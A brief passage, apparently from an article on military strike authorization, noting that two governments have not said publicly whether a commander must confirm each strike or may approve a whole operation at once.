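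Neither government has said publicly whether a commander must confirm every strike or may approve an entire operation at once, a question Centrum.cz raised about Shenzhen. Both could publish their answer without involving inspectors.
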